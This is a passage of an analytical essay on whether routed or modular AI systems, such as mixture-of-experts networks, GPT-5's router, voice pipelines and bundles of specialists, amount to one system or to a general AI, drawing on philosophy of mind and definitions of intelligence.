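The word "expert" suggests a specialist in a subject such as mathematics or French. If the experts were specialists, the network would be a sort of bundle of separate parts. To test this, the researchers sorted the experts into families by the kind of text the router sent them, and wrote down in advance what each family was supposed to do. They then disabled the families and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of experts chosen at random. The Arabic family behaved like a separate part, but the other apparent specialists were entangled with the rest of the network, and the experts that received the most traffic were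 redundant. Where the router sends a token is therefore poor evidence of what the answer depends on.

This entanglement comes from training and isn't inevitable. *EMO* (2026) made all tokens of a document draw on a shared pool of experts during pre-training. The experts then specialised by subject, and a small subset still worked when extracted from the network. The full model performed as well as an ordinary mixture of experts. Two networks with nearly the same layout can therefore have different results on the dependence test.

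### GPT-5's router, and what became of it

GPT-5's router sent each whole request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals including when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled further requests.

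OpenAI presented the two main models as successors to separate products, the fast one to GPT-4o and the reasoning one to o3. Developers could also use the reasoning model directly, without the router. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, called the ChatGPT version a "weird hybrid that switches between different models", and noted that other models still produced images and handled audio.

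Latent.Space's *GPT-5's Router* (2025) argues that the dispute over "unified" is mostly semantic, because any product with a quick path and a slow path has a router somewhere, as does a mixture of experts, and they differ only in how thick that layer is. This is partly right, but the thickness matters a great deal. A mixture of experts blends the work of several parts at every layer, for every token. GPT-5's router picked one model for a request, and the other main model contributed nothing to the reply. According to the same article, this separation lets an engineer trace a bad answer to the router, the fast model or the reasoning model, and improve one without changing the others.

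OpenAI said in the system card that it planned to integrate these capabilities into a single model "in the near future". Users complained that the router was opaque and did not always choose the most capable model, and within days OpenAI added manual settings, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In December 2025 the company removed the router for free users and those on the cheapest subscription, who then got the fast model by default, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports. By the time of GPT-5.4, in early 2026, The Decoder found the automatic function under a "Configure" menu.

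The single model arrived a year after the launch. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that one model now produced both instant answers and deeper reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, who could set the amount of thinking with a slider. OpenAI wanted moving the slider up to feel like the same model taking more time. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a button to make it think longer.

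OpenAI kept this arrangement for GPT-6. According to its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, from late November 2026, GPT-6 Sol runs the four levels from Instant to Extra High, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, runs the top level, Pro.

So OpenAI did carry out its plan for everyday use, but by replacing GPT-5's parts rather than joining them. According to Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained*, OpenAI retired both original models from ChatGPT in February 2026. Automatic switching continued for a while after one model took over both levels. Leviim reports that it ended for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026, and business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think for longer when the user has chosen Instant. Such a switch now changes how much reasoning the model does, but not which model answers.

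### Three ways to build a voice assistant

ChatGPT's voice feature has gone from three models to one, and then to two. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes the first version as a pipeline in which one model turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model turned the reply into speech. The average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The language model had no access to tone, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it couldn't produce laughter or singing.

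The connection was narrow because a transcript is roughly two thousand times smaller than the recording. One second of speech, recorded at a quality often used for speech recognition, takes up 16,000 measurements of 16 bits each, or 256,000 bits. A person says two or three words in that second, which is about 15 characters of text, or 120 bits. Most of the lost data is redundant, but the speaker's tone is lost too.

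GPT-4o replaced the pipeline with one network, which OpenAI trained end to end on text, images and audio. It responded in 0.32 seconds on average. The voice product still had a second trained part. Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that the earlier speech systems used a tiny separate model to guess when the user had finished talking.

In July 2026 OpenAI split the work up again. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents a voice model that can listen and speak at the same time, and that passes harder questions to one of the company's general models in the background. The background model was GPT-5.5 at first, and in September OpenAI let users choose GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

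Uberti and Malkani write that the task was to make a "two-model architecture feel like one system". At the start of a call, the server loads the conversation so far into the background model and keeps the session open so an answer can come back quickly. A slow search delays only its own result, while the voice continues.

OpenAI gave up the pipeline because it lost information and was slow. It separated voice from reasoning partly so that it could use each new general model with the same voice. Designs did not move steadily towards a single network, and the more integrated design was not always the better product.

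### Repeated attempts and borrowed engines

Some products run a model many times on the same question and return one answer. OpenAI describes GPT-5's Pro setting, which was of this general kind, as the ordinary reasoning model with "parallel test time compute", meaning extra computation done side by side while the model answers. One way to combine the attempts is a majority vote, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). If each attempt is right 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least three out of five will be right 68% of the time. Copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

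OpenAI regarded its safety results for the reasoning model as good evidence about the Pro setting and did not repeat the tests. In effect, it treated the parallel version as the same model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the successor, GPT-6 Pro, has been able to assign different parts of a task to several agents since October 2026, which makes it a different kind of system made up of several agents.

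A chatbot with a chess engine looks more like the bundle. The chatbot writes out the position, the engine returns a move and a score, and the chatbot explains the move to the user. Unlike anything in the bundle, though, the chatbot uses the other program's output.

### Where the tests disagree

| | Dependence | Joint training | Sharing | Joint tasks | Breaks after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
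| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture-of-experts network | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| GPT-5 at launch | No | Router learns from use of the models | Conversation text only | No | No |
| Three-model voice pipeline | No | No | Text only | In sequence only | No |
| Parallel attempts | No | Yes, same weights | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with a chess engine | No | Usually not | Text only | In sequence only | No |
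| The bundle | No | No | No | No | No |

GPT-4o's only "parts" are its layers. "In sequence only" means that the parts can combine their abilities by passing results from one to the next, but not within one step. The voice pipeline can hold a spoken conversation, which none of its models could do alone, but it can't detect sarcasm that depends on tone.

Joint training is neither necessary nor sufficient for parts to work together. Developers trained the three models in the voice pipeline separately, but the models work together in every exchange. The parallel attempts have identical weights, and so share all their training, but none has access to what the others are doing.

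Swapping is the least reliable of the tests when used alone. A car is one thing even though a mechanic can change its tyres. The success of a swap depends largely on whether the parts meet at a standard connection, and almost every language model accepts ordinary text. What else changes after the swap is more informative. A better chess engine in the bundle improves only the chess answers, while a better model behind GPT-Live improves the spoken answers on every subject that the voice model passes on.

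Counting whatever a single end-to-end training run adjusts as one AI would give a sharp boundary. This rule gives the right answer for GPT-4o and for the bundle, but it works poorly for designs in between, such as Phi-4-Multimodal, which *Omni-Persona* (2026) describes. Its developers took a finished language model, froze its parameters, and attached adapters and routers for images and speech. No single run trained the whole, yet engineers treat the result as one model with 5.6 billion parameters. The adapters also depend on the language model, but it keeps all its original abilities without them. Qwen2.5-Omni, also described in *Omni-Persona*, has a "Thinker" that understands the input and reasons in text, and a "Talker" that produces the speech.

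These cases suggest that there is no single point at which several things become one. Unity has degrees and more than one dimension, so two assemblies can each be more unified than the other in some respect. Which respect matters depends on the purpose. Someone who has to repair a system, or decide which company is responsible for a fault, needs to know which parts can be changed separately. For a forecaster who wants to know what an AI can do, the joint-task test matters most, because it shows what the bundle can't do, such as draw the chess position that its own engine recommends. On that test, GPT-5 at launch was closer to the bundle than OpenAI's phrase suggests, although both its main models were general chatbots, so a task that mixed several subjects seldom needed both.

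### Strong and weak coupling

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of such degrees in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them, but the weak ones still matter. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on some overall quantity of the others, not on their details.

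Simon's illustration was a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Every hour, each cubicle's temperature moves 40% of the way towards that of its neighbour in the same room, and 1% of the way towards that of the cubicle across the thick wall between the rooms.

| Hours | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
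| 1 | 25.8 | 23.9 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

After three hours, the cubicles in each room are within a tenth of a degree of each other, while the rooms are still 14 degrees apart. Someone who watched for an afternoon would report two independent rooms. After a hundred hours the rooms differ by only two degrees, so someone who watched for a week would see that they belong to one building. Knowing the average temperature of room B is enough to predict room A over that week.

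GPT-Live fits this description closely. From moment to moment, its voice model listens and talks without waiting for the background model, but over a few minutes it depends on the background model's results. GPT-5's router also fits, on a longer timescale. On each request the chosen model worked alone, but over time users' behaviour towards both models changed the router, partly through summary figures such as preference rates. AlphaZero is another case, because its network and search are separable in play but not in training. The bundle is completely decomposable, since nothing passes between its models, while a typical mixture of experts is hardly decomposable at all.

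Simon's idea explains why two careful people can disagree about the same program, since they may be thinking of different timescales. But it doesn't supply a threshold, and there is no standard way to measure how strongly two trained networks are coupled. Strong coupling isn't always useful either, since two programs that keep overwriting each other's memory are tightly coupled but useless.

### Brains are assemblies too

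A common objection is that people would fail this standard, because the human brain has specialised regions for vision, movement and speech.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which has a mind. In his example of a child stacking blocks, a process called Builder only turns on other processes, which find a block, pick it up and put it down. Minsky's point is that Builder alone is little more than a switch, but combined with the processes it turns on, it knows how to build towers. On this view, a system can contain routers and still be a mind.

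In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language processing are modules, which work fast, automatically and with little access to what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. But Fodor thought that the processes by which people form beliefs are not modular, because any fact a person knows may turn out to bear on any question. A remark about the weather, for instance, can change someone's mind about a train journey. Some later writers, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, have argued that specialised mechanisms extend much further than Fodor allowed.

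The objection refutes the view that one mind can't have specialised parts. It also shows that the sharing test can't apply strictly to every pair of parts, because the visual system evidently ignores the ruler. But it doesn't show that the bundle is a single system, because the brain's regions develop together, depend heavily on each other and constantly exchange signals. A person can, for example, look at a chessboard, describe it aloud and draw it from memory. Each of the bundle's models is also a finished product that would work just as well elsewhere, which isn't true of any of Minsky's small processes.

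Patients with a "split brain" are a closer comparison to a bundle of joined networks. To treat their severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In experiments that Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began in the 1960s, these patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on their left, but their left hand picked out the matching object. The philosopher Thomas Nagel concluded in *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* (1971) that these patients have no whole number of minds.

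Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two split-brain patients who could report objects on either side of their visual field, by speech or with either hand, but could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. These patients seem to be one person if the test is dependence or a single voice, but not if the test is a joint task that requires combining information from both sides. The tests of unity therefore give conflicting results for people too, once the connections between the parts are weak enough.

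### When a tool belongs to the system

Sun and colleagues leave open whether an agent's tools are part of its system, and philosophers have long argued about a similar question. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address.

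Their argument rests on the principle that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it taken place inside the head. To avoid counting every library book as part of a person's thinking, they point to features of Otto's case. He always has the notebook with him, consults it whenever it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and trusts it without checking. They also suggest, less confidently, that he must have accepted the information at some earlier time.

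Under this principle, whether the chess engine and the chatbot form a single system depends on how the chatbot uses the engine. If the chatbot consults the engine on every chess position and adopts its move, the engine does the job that a chess-playing region of the network would otherwise do, so it belongs to the system that plays chess. If the chatbot comes across a chess website during a search and reads one page, the website is not part of that system. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues falls between these cases because Stockfish was always available and always relied on, but only in positions that the network was already winning easily.

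Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that an object doesn't become part of the thinking just because it is connected to a thinking thing. A mathematician needs a pencil for a long calculation, but the pencil isn't doing any mathematics. Clark replied that no single neuron does any mathematics either, so the question is whether the part belongs to a larger process that does. His reply works better for a chess engine than for a notebook, because the engine analyses the position while the notebook only stores writing.

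Robert Rupert (2004) argued instead that external records lack the characteristic features of human memory, such as the way old associations interfere with learning new ones. If a memory must have those features, Otto is only a skilful user of a notebook. This objection has less force for AI systems, because nobody expects a network's internal chess ability to share the quirks of human cognition. But a tool can produce the same answers as an internal ability and still fail differently. For example, a chatbot that loses its connection to the engine loses nearly all of its chess strength at once.

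Whether connected components count as one system was at issue in a dispute over Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people from photographs. According to Sun and colleagues, regulators objected that the system violated privacy. The company replied that its face-recognition algorithm and its database of faces, stored as lists of numbers, were separate technical components, and that the algorithm by itself was neutral. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the European Union, Canada or Australia, mainly because privacy laws differ. The company's argument is weak on the dependence test. The algorithm can turn a photograph into numbers by itself, but it needs the database to identify a stranger, which is the service customers were paying for.

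## Covering many tasks versus being general

A bundle that fails every test of unity can still be useful, and a very large one might do almost everything that people want from an AI. A simple argument concludes that it would also be a general AI:

1. An AI is general if it can do a great many different tasks.
2. For every task, someone can build a specialised program that does it well.
3. Ordinary code can pick the right program for each request.

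A bundle with enough programs would therefore be a general AI. The argument doesn't require the programs to work as a single system, so if the argument is correct, an AI can be general without being unified.

### Scoring a bundle against a single model

Suppose there are 100 tasks. A bundle of 20 specialists scores 95% on 20 of them and zero on the rest, while a single model scores 60% on all 100.

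| | Bundle of 20 specialists | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the 100 tasks | 19% | 60% |
| Tasks with a score of 90% or more | 20 | 0 |
| Average if the bundle's 20 tasks make up 80% of requests | 76% | 60% |

The bundle is the better program when its own tasks make up more than about 63% of requests.

Suppose the builders add 80 more specialists, so that the bundle scores 95% on every task on the list. Both programs are then frozen, and an outsider devises 20 new tasks. The single model might score 45% on these, somewhat worse than on the old tasks, and the bundle has no specialist for any of them.

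| | Bundle of 100 specialists | Single model |
|---|---|---|
| Original 100 tasks | 95% | 60% |
| 20 new tasks | 0% | 45% |
| All 120 tasks | 79% | 57.5% |

The bundle still has the higher average and would keep it until there were 78 new tasks. An average over a known list measures coverage, but only the score on the new tasks measures generality, and the bundle scores lower on those. So the claim that generality means doing many tasks is ambiguous, because "many tasks" may mean a long list or include tasks nobody has listed.

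### Counting every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took the second meaning as far as it will go. They condensed many informal definitions into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned that into a formula:

```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)     (summed over all environments μ in E)
```

- π is the agent, the thing whose intelligence Υ measures.
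- μ is an environment, which sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. A game of chess is one example.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.

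Every extra bit of description halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about one in a billion.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. It plays chess very well, but chess is a complicated environment and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. This learner takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It is poor at most things, but it learns simple patterns in any environment that has them.

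A bundle of 100 fixed specialists does well in 100 environments instead of one, which is still a tiny part of the range. The bundle's router also can't rely on a label to choose a specialist, because the agent in the formula is not told which environment it is in and has to work that out from its observations and rewards.

The formula is a definition that can't be used as a test, because no program can compute *K* in general. *K* also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small, but each bit halves the weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million. A language with chess built in would give Deep Blue a much higher score. Even so, the formula defines precisely how doing many things could amount to being general, and no bundle of ordinary size comes close to meeting that standard.

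### Skill that someone else supplied

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all. If an engineer writes a chatbot with an if-statement to answer each possible question, the only intelligence involved is the engineer's, and the program just records the result of that intelligence. Training data can also improve performance without making a program more intelligent. A table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one can master any video game, given enough examples, but storing more examples doesn't improve its ability to generalise.

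Chollet therefore separates skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires it. The relevant kind of generalisation is "developer-aware", meaning that neither the system nor its developers have met the situation before. Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't test this as long as the developers know what the tasks are. His measure, slightly simplified, is

```
I = Avg_T [ ω_T × θ_T × Σ_C prob(C) × GD / (P + E) ]
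```

- θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving task *T*, and ω_T is the value placed on reaching it.
- *C* is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and prob(*C*) is its probability.
- *GD*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system's starting state and the simplest answer to its training examples do not already contain.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution built in at the start.
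- *E* stands for experience, the relevant new information that the system receives in training.

Suppose a specialist starts with 98% of the solution to its task built in, needs no training, and has a *GD* of 0.02. The last fraction is 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.02. A learner reaches the same skill with a *P* of 0.2 and an *E* of 0.3, on a task whose *GD* for that learner is 0.5. Its fraction is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, about fifty times as high. A hundred such specialists still average 0.02, so adding more of them to the bundle lets it cover more tasks without raising its intelligence in this sense.

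By this measure, a system that could already do every human job when first switched on would score close to zero, because it would have nothing left to learn. Chollet accepts this because he sees skill as only the product of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, welcomes the definition but doubts that it captures everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet them, and that Chollet's tests may measure only aptitude for one kind of puzzle.

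Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly either, because it too relies on the lengths of shortest programs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later benchmark built on his idea, instead counts the actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen and compares that with the number people need. The objection to the bundle doesn't depend on any of these formulas. If the builders knew the list of tasks, the bundle could score high on it and still fail at everything else.

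### A machine with an answer for everything

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is in effect the largest possible bundle. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A big enough team could in principle list every conversation in which all of one party's remarks are sensible, perhaps by always answering as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The machine stores this list. When someone types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. If the person replies with C, it finds the conversations that begin A, B, C, and repeats the process.

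This machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it with a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but is only relaying each one's moves to the other.

Block wanted to show that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. His machine is also an extreme case of coverage without generality. It can handle any conversation that fits within its hour, but only because its builders provided for each one.

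Block answers the objection that such a machine is impossible by saying that it only has to be conceivable, because he is challenging a claim about what intelligence is. By his own rough estimate, the machine would need 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a system works. If an enormous table of stored answers succeeds in a wide range of environments, they count it as highly intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct response to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this.

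The two sides disagree less than they seem to about machines that anyone could build. A program that handles far more requests than it has room to store answers for must work the answers out from something shorter, so its success is evidence about how it works inside. Defenders of the behavioural view could add to their definition that the system must avoid an explosion of stored cases. Block anticipated this and pointed out that such a requirement already makes the inner workings relevant. He also suggested that a program with a modest store of conversations and some tricks might do as well as most people in a long chat, since people get bored and ramble. Passing a short test with predictable questions is therefore weak evidence of generality.

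### A specialist for every task

A single bundle of specialists may not cover every task, even if someone could build a specialist for any task you name, because somebody has to name each task first. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* (2022) asks whether a general intelligence would need thousands of tasks or millions, and whether anyone could list them.

The list grows quickly once combinations are counted. A hundred abilities give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and many ordinary requests need two or three abilities together. O'Reilly's essay gives the example of a question about the significance of Black's 13th move in a game between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky, which takes both chess and language. O'Reilly sees this as a reason to connect specialised models so that they can explain themselves, and sees no need for one model with 600 abilities. But the connection then has to combine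 the models' abilities, so a bundle that only chooses between a chess engine and a chatbot can't answer the question.

The forum post *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* offers a bet that a thousand narrow networks will outperform one general AI on a real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. That may well be right for many objectives. But the bet fixes the objective in advance, so winning it would show only that narrow networks are an efficient way to cover known tasks.

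In 2023, combining specialist programs looked like the quickest route to something resembling AGI. ChatGPT made illegal chess moves and got long additions wrong, while the chess program Stockfish could beat any human player and Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service, could do the additions correctly. Advocates of modular AI expected the first systems that looked like AGI to consist of a manager program and the specialists it assigned tasks to. Engineers can test separate modules more easily, and companies can license existing models. Even a very powerful general model might call Stockfish, just as people use calculators instead of learning to multiply long numbers mentally.

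Their examples have turned out differently from one another:

- In mathematics, the general models caught up. OpenAI closed the plugin system that had connected ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha in 2024. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without a calculator or any other tool.
- In chess, the specialist kept its lead. When the website Kaggle held a tournament for general language models in August 2025, they still blundered pieces in ways that no engine would.
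- For video, the advice in 2023 was to have a chatbot write the script, a second program read it aloud and a third draw the pictures, because a single network would produce nonsense. By late 2025 Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 could generate short clips with matching speech and sound, though people still assembled longer videos from parts.

The advocates were right that leading products would be assembled from multiple components. They also thought that the component directing the others need not be the most capable, but in practice it usually is. In a coding agent, for instance, a large general model decides which of several narrow tools to use.

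### One network, 604 tasks

A single network isn't necessarily general either. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, a DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato is one model because it converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into a single sequence of tokens and used the same weights for all 604 of its training tasks.

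*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that Gato did worse than specialist agents on the control tasks. Gato also needed further training for tasks it had not seen, because its input was too short to hold enough worked examples. After that training, it usually beat a version of the network trained only on the new task, because its earlier experience helped. The Atari game Boxing was an exception.

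So the frozen network covered many tasks but had little generality. The network together with its training procedure had somewhat more generality. Chollet's measure applies to this combination, because he counts the learning procedure as part of the system. A user who has only the frozen network doesn't get the additional generality.

### The case for routing

If a single network can cover hundreds of tasks, a bundle needs some other advantage. In *Position*, a paper for ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to have proved that a system that only routes requests to specialists needs exponentially less data than a single network. They argue that such systems are the way to AGI.

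Their first step is what they call the Average Trap. A single network has to use one set of parameters for every task, while each specialist can use the set that suits its own task best. They write the single network's error as

```
L(θ_mono) ≈ Σ_k α_k × L_k(θ_k*) + Σ_k (α_k / 2) × ‖θ_mono − θ_k*‖²_(H_k)
```

Here *L_k* is the error on task *k*, α_*k* is that task's share of the work, θ_*k** is the best specialist's parameters and θ_mono is the single network's. The first sum is the specialists' error. The second is the extra error from using one set of parameters for every task, where *H_k* describes how steeply the error on task *k* rises as the parameters move away from their best values.

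Suppose a network with one parameter has to do two equally common tasks. The best value of the parameter is 0 for one task and 10 for the other, and both tasks have a steepness of 1. The best compromise is 5, which gives a penalty of 0.25 × 25 for each task, or 12.5 in total.

But two specialists have two parameters between them. If the single network also has two, it can use one for each task, and the penalty disappears. It only needs to recognise the task from the input, which Liao and colleagues already assume their router can do. They also assume that the error on each task has a single lowest point in its neighbourhood. In large networks, many different settings solve the same task equally well, and some of them may solve another task too. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less simple, but argue that the trap remains wherever tasks pull the parameters in conflicting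 directions.

Tasks that share a network do sometimes conflict. AlphaGo Zero's combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves than a separate one, though it played much better overall. In *RoboCat* (2023), a single network trained on 250 robot tasks could outperform networks trained on one task each, although it was only three to six times their size. This strongly suggests that the benefits of learning tasks together sometimes outweigh the compromises.

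The second step is the routing formula:

```
f(x) = Σ_k 1[π(x) = k] × f_k(φ_k(x))
```

The router π takes the input *x* and returns a specialist's number. The bracket equals 1 for that specialist and 0 for the others, so only that specialist's term remains. The function φ_*k* reduces the input to the few features that matter for task *k*, and *f_k* produces the answer. This is the bundle's chain of if-statements in mathematical notation.

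Liao and colleagues then compare how fast the errors shrink as the number of training examples, *N*, grows. The input has *D* dimensions, meaning that it takes *D* numbers to describe, but each task really varies along only a few of them, at most *d*. Leaving out constants, the single network's error is *N*^(−1/*D*), while *K* specialists that share the examples equally have a total error of about *K* × (*N*/*K*)^(−1/*d*). With a million examples, 10 tasks, *D* = 20 and *d* = 2, the single network's error is 0.50 and the specialists' is 0.03. To get its error down to 0.1, the single network would need 10^20 examples, compared with 100,000 for the specialists. (The advantage is exponential in the number of dimensions. As the data grow, the ratio between the errors follows an ordinary power law, although the paper calls this exponential too.)

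The result depends on the figure for the single network, which assumes that the network must learn about the whole 20-dimensional space, including the parts where no input ever falls. A thousand sensors spread along a ten-metre wire coiled up in a warehouse are a centimetre apart along the wire, however large the warehouse is. Similarly, a program that answers each question by looking up the most similar example benefits from the simplicity of each task without a router, provided that the tasks are well separated.

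Real networks must do something similar. A small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. With *D* that high, a billion examples would reduce the error by about a hundredth of one per cent, yet networks learned to recognise such images years ago.

Liao and colleagues concede part of this by placing the mixture of experts in the same routing regime as their specialists. A mixture of experts is one network by most of the tests of unity, so the theory's results about routing do not justify separate models. They attribute the remaining advantage of separate agents to abilities outside the routing formula, such as reasoning in several steps and using external tools.

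### Tasks that overlap and routers that err

The calculation also assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Liao and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix by multiplying the penalty by (1 − γ), where γ is the proportion of structure that the tasks share. The specialists then keep some advantage unless the tasks share all their structure. But this adjustment only reduces the single network's penalty, and shared structure can also help the network learn. If ten tasks all require English grammar and each has 100,000 examples, the single network learns grammar from a million examples, while each specialist learns it from 100,000.

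They assume perfect routing for the headline comparison, but analyse routing errors separately and find that these increase with the number of specialists. For a router that is itself a neural network, the bound on the error rate grows with the square root of *K*/*N*, where *N* is now the number of examples used to train the router. Going from 10 specialists to 1,000 makes the bound ten times as large, unless the router gets a hundred times as much data. For a router built from decision trees, the increase is roughly threefold. Each mistake also lowers performance more, because narrower specialists are less useful outside their own field. In the bundle of 100 specialists above, a router that is right 90% of the time would lower the score from 95% to 85.5%.

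The paper derives an ideal number of specialists from these results. The term *K* × *C* / *N*^(1/*d*) is supposed to fall as specialists are added, but as printed it rises with *K*. An ideal number follows only if dividing the work further also makes each task simpler.

A more important problem for the bundle argument is that π(*x*) always returns a number from 1 to *K*, with no value for "none of these". The theory also measures errors only over the *K* tasks that the system was built for. Even if every step were sound, the theory would establish that bundles are an efficient way to cover known tasks, but it would not apply to the 20 new tasks in the example.

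### Does the router have to be general?

An unforeseen request can leave the difficult part of a task to the router. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt states that 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, then asks for 8 − 3. Every leading language model that Chang tested treated the minus sign as plus and answered 11. A bundle would recognise arithmetic, send 8 − 3 to its calculator and get 5. To get 11, its router would have to detect the change of meaning and send 8 + 3 instead, leaving the calculator only the addition.

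Chang argues that today's AI mainly lacks a layer that selects what is relevant, checks the results, remembers commitments and decides when to stop. This supports the view that coordination is a hard problem in its own right, which a few lines of code can't solve. It gives less support to the bundle argument, because the layer would coordinate large language models, which have learned a vast range of patterns and which Chang considers indispensable.

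A router does not need to be good at everything its specialists do. For example, it can recognise a chess problem without being able to solve it. In some fields it does not even need to understand the request, because it can send the request to every specialist and keep whichever answer passes a check. This works for computer code with a full set of tests. It also works, slowly, where the system receives a reward after each attempt, since Legg and Hutter's crude learner could then discover which specialist to use. But most new requests have no ready-made check, and judging an answer requires understanding what the person wanted.

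The router therefore needs to interpret unfamiliar requests, divide them into parts that the specialists can handle, and judge the results, which code that only matches requests to a list can't do. These abilities are a large part of what people mean by generality, even if they involve no expert skill.

The general component can also be elsewhere in the assembly. The small bundle with the chess engine and the image generator sends all remaining requests to a chatbot, so on new tasks it would score whatever the chatbot scored, rather than zero. Adding more chess engines would not change that score.

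A bundle could also build a new specialist whenever it meets a request that none of its existing ones can handle. Chollet notes that the two kinds of generalisation, with and without regard to the developers, become the same if the developers count as part of the system. A company that keeps adding specialists to its bundle is general in this sense, because its engineers are general. If software took over the engineers' work, the bundle could be general too, even if its parts were only loosely joined.

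## Teams of AI agents counted as one AI

A team of AI agents might be general even if none of its members is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a very powerful version of such a team, a "collective superintelligence" made up of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds anything that exists now across many very general fields. He contrasted it with a speed superintelligence, which does what a person can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

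Bostrom thought collectives do best on work that splits into parts, such as building a space shuttle or running a chain of hamburger restaurants. To illustrate a loose collective, he imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times as many people. MegaEarth would make discoveries much faster than we do, but it would still be a crowd of separate minds. Bostrom thought the crowd might eventually become a unified intellect if its inhabitants kept getting better at communicating and working on problems together. He gave no threshold for this, so in his account, too, being one thing is a matter of degree.

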